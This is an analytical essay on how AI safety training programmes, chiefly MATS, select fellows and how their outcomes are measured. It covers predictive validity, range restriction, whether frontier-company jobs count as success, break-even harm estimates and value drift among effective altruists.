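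Roughly the top 600 went on to the third stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, though one table lists 791 third-stage applicants in the empirical track alone. MATS then made offers to about 120 people, or about 5% of all applicants. Kidd's figure of 15% may describe earlier rounds or a different way of counting.

The composite score agreed fairly well with the mentors' choices. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures this agreement by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 for everyone in the empirical track, partly because a rule kept low scorers from reaching the mentors. Among those who did reach them, it was 0.68. Both figures show only that two sets of selectors tended to favour the same people.

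### Predicting how fellows perform

A better test is whether applications predict how well fellows do once they arrive. MATS's mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment" (how far the fellow shares the programme's aims). MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the average of these ratings with what MATS knew about the fellows when they applied, such as their education, coding score and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for their publication record and motivation.

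| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in ratings explained | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 0–2% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 23–26% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 12–15% |

The last column is necessary because a formula with many inputs will fit a small group quite well by luck. With seven to nine inputs and about 60 people, even random numbers would seem to explain 11 to 17% of the variance. (The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many inputs the analysis used.)

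The summary claims that applications explain "at most ~25%" of the variance, but two of the published results are higher. The claim happens to be about right after the correction, which the analysis did not make. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives the sample size for the first two cohorts as both 37 and 58, another sign that nobody checked the document carefully.

Explaining a quarter of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which in the invented example above raised the number of good picks from 20 to 52. The eighth cohort's result is therefore quite encouraging, while the seventh's is close to zero. We can't tell which result is typical from three small cohorts that differ so much.

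The clearest negative result concerns CodeSignal, a standard coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted who got in, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, though giving anyone caught cheating a score of zero probably raised that figure. Among people who became fellows, however, the test's correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, and about −0.09 when pooled (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to 0.05). The paper recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

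In a different check, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite score with scores on a five-hour engineering exercise that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed for the fellows they mentor jointly. Among the 87 people who completed the exercise, the correlation was 0.05 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26), so a weak relationship is still possible.

All these comparisons measure success by mentors' ratings, which is questionable. Mentors may rate fellows against what they expect of a typical fellow, in which case average ratings would stay the same even if admissions improved. The averages did stay between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. Ratings also barely agree with MATS's other measure of performance, the grade reviewers give each fellow's research plan. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the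 two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts, and the grades did not predict later publications either. Selectors can hardly predict success well when their programme's own measures of it disagree this much.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses applications to predict only one later outcome, publications, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78. These figures are probably too high, because the formula was tested on the same people used to build it, as few as 21 in one cohort. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' mark for publications before MATS. This is plausible, since *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* found that scientists who went on to faculty posts had produced more first-author papers before finishing their doctorates.

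### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

The coding test may be more useful than it looks. MATS has mentors' ratings only for people it admitted, and most of them had good scores. When scores in a group differ little, even a useful test can appear to predict very little, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Here are ten invented applicants, with their test scores and how well each would perform in the programme, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

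| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.83. A programme that admits the four highest scorers gets the four best performers. But among those four the correlation is zero, so an organiser who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that the test was worthless.

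Selecting on several criteria makes the problem worse. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to medical school whose test scores and school grades were unrelated. The school admitted the 20% with the highest combined scores. Among those admitted, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, because anyone with a poor test result needed excellent grades to get in. The test's correlation with success in the course fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

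A standard correction for the simplest case, in which the school selects on one score alone, is:

*r*(all applicants) = *u* × *r* ÷ √(1 + (*u*² − 1) × *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the people admitted, and *u* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those admitted. If *r* is zero, the corrected figure is zero too, whatever *u* is, so the formula can't raise the estimated correlation for MATS's coding test. Fellows' coding scores were also probably only 6 to 12% less spread out than applicants', judging by how well the test predicted admission.

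Selecting on several criteria could have hidden more of the link between coding scores and performance. MATS presumably admitted weak coders only if they had other strengths, and those strengths would have raised their later ratings. If the overall judgement behind an offer correlates at 0.5 with performance, a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.2 between coding scores and performance among all applicants would fall close to zero among fellows. Range restriction could therefore easily hide a slightly useful coding test, but not plausibly a very good one. There is still a case for giving the test less weight, but "does not predict performance" is too strong a conclusion about the 2,200 applicants.

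The composite score's near-zero correlation with the engineering exercise is less informative, because everyone who took the exercise had passed several earlier rounds, partly on the basis of that score.

American universities have had this argument for years over the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* argues that studies within highly selective programmes show nothing about how low scorers would do, because those programmes admit almost none. In *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) studied a biomedical programme at Vanderbilt University that collected GRE scores but did not use them for admission, so its students ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. The scores still did not predict how the students did. A narrow range of scores is therefore a reason to withhold judgement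 about a test, but some tests will turn out to be poor predictors even when the range is wide.

Among programmes whose alumni have been followed into their careers, the closest parallel to an AI safety fellowship is the MD-PhD, a long American course meant to produce doctors who do research. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) covered 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes. College grades, admission test scores and the time between college and medical school did not predict who ended up in a research-oriented workplace or who spent at least half their time on research. Even the top and bottom fifths for grades and test scores did not differ on these outcomes.

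At two of the universities, Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committee's overall score for each student, which took account of interviews. Adding it did not help them predict which students would drop out or where graduates would work. But the study included only people who had been admitted, and about 80% of the 4,659 alumni were in the intended kinds of workplace. The committees may have been good at turning away people who would never have become researchers, and poor only at ranking the students they admitted.

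### Interviews and first impressions

Judging people in person is not obviously more accurate. A researcher who posts as LawrenceC argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that newcomers take rejection too seriously, and had met a few who gave up on AI safety after MATS turned them down. The post includes a small exercise by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher then rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now.

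The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. We can't tell from this how well the first impressions predicted the later ratings, because the researcher doesn't report the standard deviation of each set. The correlation between the two sets would be close to zero if that figure was 1, and nearly 0.6 if it was 1.5.

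The exercise does show that the researcher failed to spot the best people. The two they now rate highest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The first ratings were probably even less accurate than they appear, because the researcher reconstructed them from memory, already knowing how people had turned out.

Observing candidates for longer helps less than selectors might hope. Beth Barnes, who was then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told LawrenceC that she had often felt very uncertain about hiring decisions even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Their performance also seemed to depend on how much attention she had given them. Barnes herself had twice come close to being fired. Stories like hers show that early judgements can be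 badly wrong, but people who kept failing after a bad start are less likely to tell theirs.

Two student groups in the effective altruism movement checked how well their own selection worked. The Yale group interviewed and scored applicants to an introductory fellowship, and admitted about 15 each round. Its organisers later ranked the participants from four rounds in 2019 and 2020 by how involved they had become, from running the group to dropping out. The correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. With so few people, the true average correlation could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2.

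Readers of the Yale results immediately raised range restriction, the problem that outcomes are missing for rejected applicants. The organisers replied that they had rejected few people, having interviewed only 22 for about 15 places in the two spring rounds. They could not compare participants with rejected applicants, because almost none of the rejected applicants had become involved later, and the few who did had reapplied and got in. They decided to stop ranking people and accept everyone above a basic standard. This saves effort and produces the data they had lacked, since a group that admits everyone it interviews can see how its low scorers turn out.

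The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) ran a similar analysis and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its total application score explained about 35% of the variance in participants' overall performance. Weighting each part of the application separately raised this to 69%, but using that many inputs with one small class would produce a high figure even by chance.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. LSE's measure of performance included how well people contributed to discussions, which Yale had not measured. LSE's total score did not predict involvement with the group either. LSE's interviews did predict the quality of people's contributions, but those interviews were themselves group discussions, perhaps judged by some of the same facilitators. People's performance on a task best predicts how they will do on similar tasks, which fits with the employers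 who told MATS that they trusted having worked with someone more than an interview.

### Predicting motive

Mentors can watch a fellow do research, but a fellow's motives are harder to observe. Applicants also have a reason to describe their motives favourably, because they are competing for places.

MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank risks from AI, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants from the top fifth on this score and 3.8% from the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them. The author calls the risk question a cheap and effective screen, but it screens for what mentors like. An applicant who has read the usual arguments can give the expected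 order without caring about the risks, and a sincere applicant may disagree with that order. The score also adds little to the composite score. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, including it raised the AUC by 0.028, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Applicants also adapt to whatever selectors treat as a sign of commitment. Brass and colleagues write that MD-PhD committees may see a gap after college as evidence of commitment to research. Partly for that reason, most applicants now take one, usually to work full-time in research, and the length of the gap did not predict who became a researcher. At LSE, people who scored higher for altruism on their written applications tended to be more involved in the group, but those who scored higher for commitment tended to be less involved. The group measured involvement only during the fellowship,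 so neither result is strong evidence about lasting motives.

The mission-alignment rating may be better because mentors give it after working with the fellow. But mentors who think highly of a fellow tend to mark her up on everything. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one general factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variance in the four ratings. Much of the mission-alignment rating therefore reflects how good the mentor thinks the fellow is overall, rather than what her aims are.

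The mission alignment rating is not entirely redundant, though. The general factor accounts for about 49 to 61% of its variance, compared with 65 to 72% for domain skill. Some of the remaining variance will be noise, but some may be real information about motive. The author considers everything beyond the general factor too small to interpret and says the second factor accounts for 10 to 15% of the variance, but the figure in the accompanying table is 21 to 23%.

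Coding scores provide a hint that the rating measures something separate. Their correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, which pool to about −0.25, so better coders tended to get lower marks for alignment. This doesn't mean that good programmers care less about safety, because selection could produce the same pattern. If MATS admitted some people mainly for technical skill and others mainly for commitment, the two would be negatively correlated among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants, as with test scores and grades in the simulated medical school.

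Even an accurate rating of a fellow's mission alignment would describe her motives only during the few months when MATS was paying her and most of her colleagues shared its aims. It would not show what she did when a better-paid job or a different research topic came along. MATS has mentors' ratings for about 370 fellows across four cohorts, the earliest of whom finished roughly two years ago. It also surveyed alumni about their jobs in 2025, but the analysis uses the survey only to describe where they went, and does not compare their mission-alignment ratings with their current work.

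## Does a job at a frontier AI company count as success?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and pay very well. Each employs some people to make its models safer and many others to make them more capable. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether a graduate who joins one of these companies has done what their programme trained them for.

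Their answers can greatly change a placement rate. Suppose that 45 of 100 alumni do safety work at nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Another 35 work at frontier companies: 20 on safety teams, 10 on work that makes models both safer and more capable, and 5 on capabilities teams. The other 20 have left AI.

| Who counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People doing safety work outside frontier companies | 45% |
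| Those people and the companies' safety teams | 65% |
| The same, plus people whose work serves both purposes | 75% |
| Everyone who works on AI | 80% |

Someone who thinks that capabilities work does harm would want to subtract the last five people, not just leave them out.

The published counts are too coarse for a table like this. In reply to a reader, Clay gave a rough estimate that 4.5% of the 647 fellows in his dataset, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The true share doing capabilities work could be lower, because that figure may include lawyers and policy staff, or higher, because it leaves out people on safety teams whose work makes models more capable.

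MATS's own figures have changed. Its 2024 survey found 56 people in safety work and one in capabilities work. A comment under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, evidently from someone at MATS (it refers to "our alumni"), uses data that follow careers over time and gives a ratio of eight people in safety work to one in capabilities work. If 75% of alumni do safety work, as MATS reports, that ratio would put about 9% in capabilities work, or around 40 of the roughly 450 people who had been through the programme by 2025. The comment doesn't explain how MATS classified the jobs, but one would expect the capabilities share to rise once MATS counted people who had ignored its survey and alumni had had longer to change jobs.

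### Safety, capabilities or both

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sorts jobs by their main effect. The jobs it considers most likely to reduce risk include alignment research, writing company policies for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. It argues that people can do useful work in these jobs even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. It says the great majority of other jobs, including those in marketing and fundraising, mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner.

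80,000 Hours thought that, among technical jobs, training ever larger models did the most to speed up AI progress, and that work done after this first stage of training ("post-training") did less. The second judgement now looks wrong, because AI companies soon began to get large gains in reasoning from using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in post-training. An alumnus on a post-training team may now be doing some of the company's most important capabilities work.

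Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of work that serves both purposes. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers developed the method to make models do what people want. It also helped turn models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT successful.

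In January 2026, Kidd said on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared safety to a plane's steering and capabilities to its engine. In his analogy, people board the plane once they see that it will land where they want, and then they want a faster engine. He was "50-50" on whether training AI with human feedback had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. He thought that somebody else would soon have developed it, and that the safety field was then too small to have done much with an extra year or two. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up AI, but says that people disagree strongly about which research does.

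Kidd can't decide about the most famous case after several years, so someone reading LinkedIn profiles is unlikely to be able to judge the ordinary ones. Newer cases are no easier to judge. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worried that getting AI to do alignment research is uncomfortably close to getting AI to build better AI. A company could presumably have automated researchers like those of Chen and colleagues work on a capabilities benchmark.

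The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. A good character could make Claude safer and would also make it a better product. Carlsmith's motives don't help classify the job, because they don't change what the company can do with his work. A programme could report such mixed cases as a separate category and let readers decide how to count them.

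### The ratio argument

Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that programmes that send some people into capabilities work can still improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The commenter's invented example starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS trains 1,000 people and half go to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7:1. The commenter thought an even split was a very pessimistic assumption.

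The commenter credits the general idea to Kidd, though the commenter's numbers are not in Kidd's post, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Kidd claims there that an additional typical MATS fellow in safety is worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. His reasons are that safety has more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation".

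The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is exactly the right measure under some simple assumptions. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 50,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers that takes five years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 5,000 researcher-years of work. With 500 more people on each side it takes about four years and nine months, during which the 1,500 safety researchers do about 7,100. Dangerous AI arrives three months sooner, but over 40% more safety work has been done by then. In this model, total safety work is 50,000 divided by the ratio, so a lower ratio always means more safety work.

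However, the same reasoning would also justify much worse programmes. If 900 of the 1,000 trainees went into capabilities and only 100 into safety, the ratio would still improve slightly, from 10:1 to 9.9:1. A programme improves the ratio whenever it sends fewer than ten people to capabilities for each one it sends to safety. Using the starting ratio as the test therefore assumes that it takes ten capabilities researchers to cancel out one safety researcher, which is the point in dispute.

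The model also rests on the assumption that more people can finish any safety work sooner. Passing a law takes months however many people work on it, and so does research in which each step depends on the last. For work like this, extra people can't make up for the three lost months. But if AI progress is limited more by computer chips than by researchers, 500 extra capabilities researchers would bring dangerous AI forward by less than three months.

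### The break-even share

It is clearer to state the disputed quantity openly. Let *s* be the good that an average new safety researcher does, *c* the harm that an average new capabilities researcher does, and *p* the share of trainees who go into capabilities, leaving out those who do neither. If none of them would have worked on AI without the programme, training does more good than harm when:

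(1 − *p*) × *s* > *p* × *c*, which means *p* < *s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

| Harm of one capabilities entrant, compared with the good of one safety entrant | Training helps if the share going to capabilities is below |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% |
| One tenth | 91% |
| One fifth | 83% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Eight times as large | 11% |

Kidd's 2023 estimate corresponds to the rows for a tenth and a fifth. The commenter who gave the eight-to-one ratio suggests that one hundredth is now closer to the truth, but says a tenth "isn't crazy".

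A ratio of eight to one means that *p* is 11%. MATS would therefore pass easily on Kidd's view, and would still pass if a capabilities entrant did three times as much harm as a safety entrant did good. Clay's figures are 80% in safety and 4.5% at frontier companies outside safety teams. If the two groups don't overlap, *p* is about 5%, and MATS would fail only if a capabilities entrant did more than about 18 times as much harm as a safety entrant did good.

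These margins are smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, Kidd compares typical people, but the formula uses averages, which a few people can change a lot. Suppose 99 of 100 capabilities entrants each do a tenth as much harm as a safety entrant does good, and the other, perhaps by starting a company, does harm equal to 300 times that good. The average harm is then 3.1 times the good, and the break-even share falls from 91% to 24%. Second, MATS alumni in capabilities work are unlikely to be typical. MATS selects them for technical skill, and someone on a frontier company's pretraining team does more to advance capabilities than someone working on pointless image generation.

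The other reason is displacement, since an alumnus who joins a safety team may only replace a runner-up who is nearly as good. 80,000 Hours argues that high salaries and fast hiring at frontier companies suggest a shortage of talent, in which case a capabilities hire adds closer to a full person's work. If displacement removes 70% of *s* and none of *c*, the break-even share falls from 91% to 75% in the row where *c* is one tenth of *s*. In the row where *c* is three times *s*, it falls from 25% to 9%, which is below MATS's 11%.

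Field-building may already have produced some of the extreme cases. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to get people working on catastrophic risk, and that if they count, those efforts have probably done far more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the benefit of a movement that had warned about AI for years and that people now turn to for advice. Asya agrees that both should be counted, but is more optimistic about the net effect. She doubts that the movement sped AI up by much, and thinks that without it the world would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them. She also expects the movement to speed AI up much less from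 now on, since so many other people are now putting money and effort into AI.

### What people would have done anyway

The formula should also include a baseline, because some trainees would have gone into capabilities work without the programme. Training helps if *s* times the number of people it adds to safety is greater than *c* times the number it adds to capabilities. The number added to capabilities is negative if the programme draws more people away from that work than it leads into it.

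Suppose that 80 of a programme's 100 alumni work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere. The table shows the total effect, measured in safety entrants, for two invented baselines.

| The same people without the programme | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Total effect if *c* is a tenth of *s* | Total effect if *c* is three times *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 safety, 25 capabilities, 30 elsewhere | 35 | −15 | +36.5 | +80 |
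| 70 safety, 2 capabilities, 28 elsewhere | 10 | 8 | +9.2 | −14 |

Both programmes would publish the same placement rate. The programme in the first row has drawn 15 people away from capabilities work, so the more harmful that work is, the better the programme looks. The one in the second row has mostly trained people who were going into safety anyway, and has given eight others a way into a frontier company.

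Kidd believes that MATS is closer to the first case. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* he points out that the typical fellow was already a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and says that most would have worked in AI anyway. That seems likely, but an engineer who trains frontier models and would otherwise have built a shop's recommendation system contributes much more to capabilities, even though both jobs are in AI. To measure this, a study of rejected applicants would have to record which team people joined as well as which field.

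### Safety teams inside the companies

So far *s* has been positive for everyone in safety work. The strongest critics of frontier companies deny that it is positive for those companies' own safety teams. In their view, a company applies any safety result that makes its next model more useful, points to its safety staff as proof that it is responsible, and keeps racing to build more capable models. They advise engineers to turn down all jobs at these companies, including safety jobs.

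In the invented example at the start of this section, if only the five people on capabilities teams do harm, each would have to do 15 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good for the programme to be harmful overall. If all 35 people at frontier companies do harm, each would have to do only 1.3 times as much. A disagreement about how to class the safety teams therefore matters far more than any likely error in Clay's 4.5%.

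People who join these teams mostly cite access and influence as their reasons. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists large amounts of computing power and models that outsiders can't use as advantages, and describes much of the companies' practical safety research as the best in the world. 80,000 Hours adds that one company's policies can spread to others. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on the precautions it would take as its models became more able, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year, apparently influenced by it.

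Access to frontier models matters less for research than this suggests. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* found that only 6.5% of the 2023 safety papers it examined, and 1.9% of those from 2025, depended on frontier models, though better models often made the research easier. The figures may be low partly because researchers outside frontier companies can only publish what they can do with the models they have. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers can do excellent work on understanding models' inner workings without the newest models. He thought that research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one does need evidence from frontier models.

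The case for joining is therefore strongest for work that outsiders cannot do, such as testing a model before its release, monitoring it while it is in use inside the company, or protecting it from theft. A graduate who studies small public models at a frontier company could probably do much the same research at a nonprofit, without lending the company her reputation.

Influence is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, addressed to OpenAI's staff, gives three examples of people from the company using their position. In the first, employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities got clarifications and commitments from the company. The other two examples are of people who had left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*.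 A count of alumni taken while those two were at OpenAI would have missed what made their time there valuable. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best available, but even it says that hoping to change a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason for taking one.

Nicholas Carlini, in *Career update*, gave two personal reasons for moving to Anthropic in 2025. He was fairly confident that people there cared about the same safety problems he did and would let him work on them, and he could leave after two months if he was wrong. He had just left another large company because it had obstructed his research, so he knew he might be wrong about Anthropic too. Leaving may be harder for other people. 80,000 Hours warns that companies often structure pay to reward people who stay, and that some employees find it hard to leave when they think they should.

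Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years because he thought that Anthropic and its competitors were acting irresponsibly. PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge can come to share the critics' view of the race, but not whether the safety teams make that race more or less dangerous.

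The high stakes of AI make the decision whether to join a frontier company more important, but they don't favour either answer. People often argue for joining on the grounds that raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01% would be a huge achievement for one person. That is true, but lowering the chance by the same amount would be an equally huge harm.

### Selecting for skill and prestige

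Habryka worries mainly about where programmes lead people. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he says he can predict fairly confidently which kinds of field-building will do good and which will do harm. In short, he expects harm from programmes that mostly put people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good from those that mostly put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

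By this test, a fellowship could do harm even if every fellow's first job were on a safety team. Jobs at frontier companies are prestigious and very well paid, so a fellowship known for leading to them will attract people who want prestige and money. If it selects for machine-learning skill, it will admit many of these people. MATS's better coders got low marks for mission alignment, which is consistent with this worry, though selection alone could explain those marks.

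Kidd's 2023 post describes several safeguards. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in outlets that people worried about AI already read, paid much less than an industry internship, and required applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk. These measures probably deterred some careerists when MATS was small. For its much larger summer 2026 round, MATS sponsored the podcast The Cognitive Revolution to reach more people.

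MATS's defenders reply that people can do valuable safety research without being worried about catastrophe, for example by building good tools for other researchers. That is surely true while they are on a safety team, but they have less reason than worried colleagues to turn down a better offer from a capabilities team.

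## What is value drift, and how has it been measured?

Value drift is a change over time in what a person cares about. Training programmes worry that participants will drift away from the aims they held when they were trained. A safety researcher who cares less about the aims that brought her into the field is less likely to turn down a better-paid capabilities job.

The term "value drift" comes from discussions of AI. Members of the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning well, were using it by 2010, apparently to describe an AI whose goals shift as it improves itself. Effective altruists later applied it to people, though one of them has pointed out that most of us would just call it changing priorities. Nearly all the figures on value drift come from effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety programmes grew, because there is much less evidence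 about AI safety researchers.

The rate of value drift matters most to people who plan to do good later. Studies of effective altruists have produced annual rates of both 2% and 11%. Suppose 100 students intend to spend eight years on degrees and ordinary jobs before they start safety work. If the group loses 2% of its members a year, 85 will remain after eight years, compared with 39 if it loses 11%.

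### Four reasons for leaving

Four people who have stopped doing safety work can have identical LinkedIn profiles and quite different reasons for stopping.

Some people come to care about other things over time, which is called value drift. Marisa Jurczyk's undergraduate thesis on the subject opens with a fictional man called Albert, who reads a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, pledges half of his consultant's salary to a malaria charity and helps run a local group. Five years later, he gives 1% of his salary to his child's school and drives a Ferrari. He can afford to give more than ever, and nothing in the story suggests that he has changed his mind about malaria.

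Other people change their beliefs about the world. Peter Hurford, who has analysed the movement's surveys, identified strongly with the atheist movement from 2009 to 2011 and then lost interest. He says his values and beliefs both changed to some extent, and that he no longer thinks reducing the influence of religion is important. A purer case would be a safety researcher who still cares about the same people but moves to malaria research because she now thinks dangerous AI is 50 years away.

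A third group loses motivation. One person Jurczyk interviewed said their drift was mostly a matter of valuing their health and sanity a lot more, rather than valuing effective altruism less. Someone who is exhausted can fail to do the work even if they agree with every argument for it.

The fourth reason is lost opportunity. In an online discussion of value drift, a woman wrote that after she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having an impact and might want to stay at home. Nobody asked the baby's father, who was also a member. She still cared, but people often heard about openings by word of mouth, and she wondered how many she had missed because others assumed she wasn't interested.

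These people would need different things to come back. The mother needs someone to tell her about a suitable project, and the exhausted interviewee may need a long rest. The researcher would need evidence that dangerous AI is closer than she thinks. Albert would probably not come back. A drop-out rate is the share of a group that stops taking part for any reason, so it counts all four, although only Albert's case is value drift in the strict sense.

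One reason can also lead to another. People partly infer what they value from what they do, so someone who joins a bank because she can't find a safety job may eventually want what the bank rewards. Joey Savoie, who made the best-known estimate of value drift, describes a student called Alice, a composite of people he had known, whose values drift without her ever deciding to stop caring. Her effective altruism group falls apart while she is away on an internship. She then has a hard year of study, meets a partner who doesn't share her interest, and takes a consulting job that she says will build her skills.

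### Is leaving always drift?

Calling every departure "drift" assumes that the community was right. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that members use the word for people who become less committed to the movement and never for people who become more so. The 20 people whose direction BlueDot believes it changed had also drifted, judged by their earlier plans. The critic also worries that "drift" sounds like something that happens to people against their will. If members learn to fear it, they may resist changing their minds even when they have good reasons.

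Another commenter replied that a focus on leaving is natural because these discussions are about keeping people in the movement, and that people often talk about "positive impact" without saying whose values they mean. That is a fair defence of the term as shorthand, but it doesn't help with interpreting a drop-out rate. If the community is wrong about something important, the first people to notice may be among the first to leave, and a very low drop-out rate would be a bad sign.

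Jurczyk points out that people think their own values are good, more or less by definition. Those who leave the movement and those who stay are therefore both poor judges of whether a change in values was for the better. She assumes in her research that it is better for people to keep the movement's values, but says she is highly uncertain about this.

A funder can partly avoid the problem by asking whether the people whose training it funded are still pursuing its aims, without claiming that those aims are correct. But it can't count every departure as a failure of the programme, because some people may have learned to think more clearly and concluded that they should do something else.

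### Savoie's 38 acquaintances

In 2018, after about five years in the effective altruism movement, Savoie listed the people he had met in his first year and still knew well enough to say what had become of them. He included only those who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a group or pledging part of their income. He put 16 in a "50%" group, for whom doing good came first in most decisions, and 22 in a "10%" group, for whom it was one consideration among several. The percentages stand for commitment as well as money, so someone working very long hours for a charity could be in the 50% group.

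Over five years, 9 of the 16 highly committed people and 8 of the 22 less committed people stayed at about the same level. Nobody moved from the less committed group to the highly committed one. Savoie didn't count switching causes, such as from AI safety to malaria, as value drift.

The losses are 44% and 64% over five years. To convert them to yearly rates, assume that the same fraction of the remaining people leaves each year:

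yearly rate = 1 − (share who stayed)^(1 ÷ number of years)

This gives about 11% a year for the highly committed group (1 − (9/16)^(1/5)) and about 18% for the less committed group. Dividing 44% by five gives 9%, which is too low because fewer people are left to lose each year.

These rates are very uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for 7 drop-outs in 16 runs from roughly 23% to 67%, equivalent to between 5% and 20% a year. For 14 in 22, it runs from about 43% to 80%. The two intervals overlap so much that the headline figures alone don't show that more committed people are more likely to stay.

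In answer to a follow-up question, Savoie said that about three quarters of the people who left the 50% group had moved down to the 10% level, so only about 2 of the original 16 had fallen below 10%. In the 10% group, 14 of 22 had. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but some of it arises because people who start at 50% have further to fall before dropping below 10%.

Savoie acknowledges that he tends to stay friends with dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave, so the true losses among people he met that year were probably higher. He also seems to have sorted people into groups after he knew who had stayed.

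Savoie measured how much people did, though he called it value drift. He later explained that he used the term for changes in both values and actions, and that he would exclude someone who had clearly lost the capacity to work, for example because of a wrist injury. He found no single cause. Many people had changed after leaving university, moving city, marrying or having children, and those events could fit any of the four reasons. Most of the people he talked to about it had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

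### Todd's review

In 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours combined Savoie's figures with several other estimates, some of them unpublished. He avoided the argument over the word "drift" by estimating a drop-out rate, without judging whether people had good reasons for dropping out. He counted people as drop-outs only if they had both stopped engaging with the effective altruism community and stopped working on paths it commonly considers high-impact.

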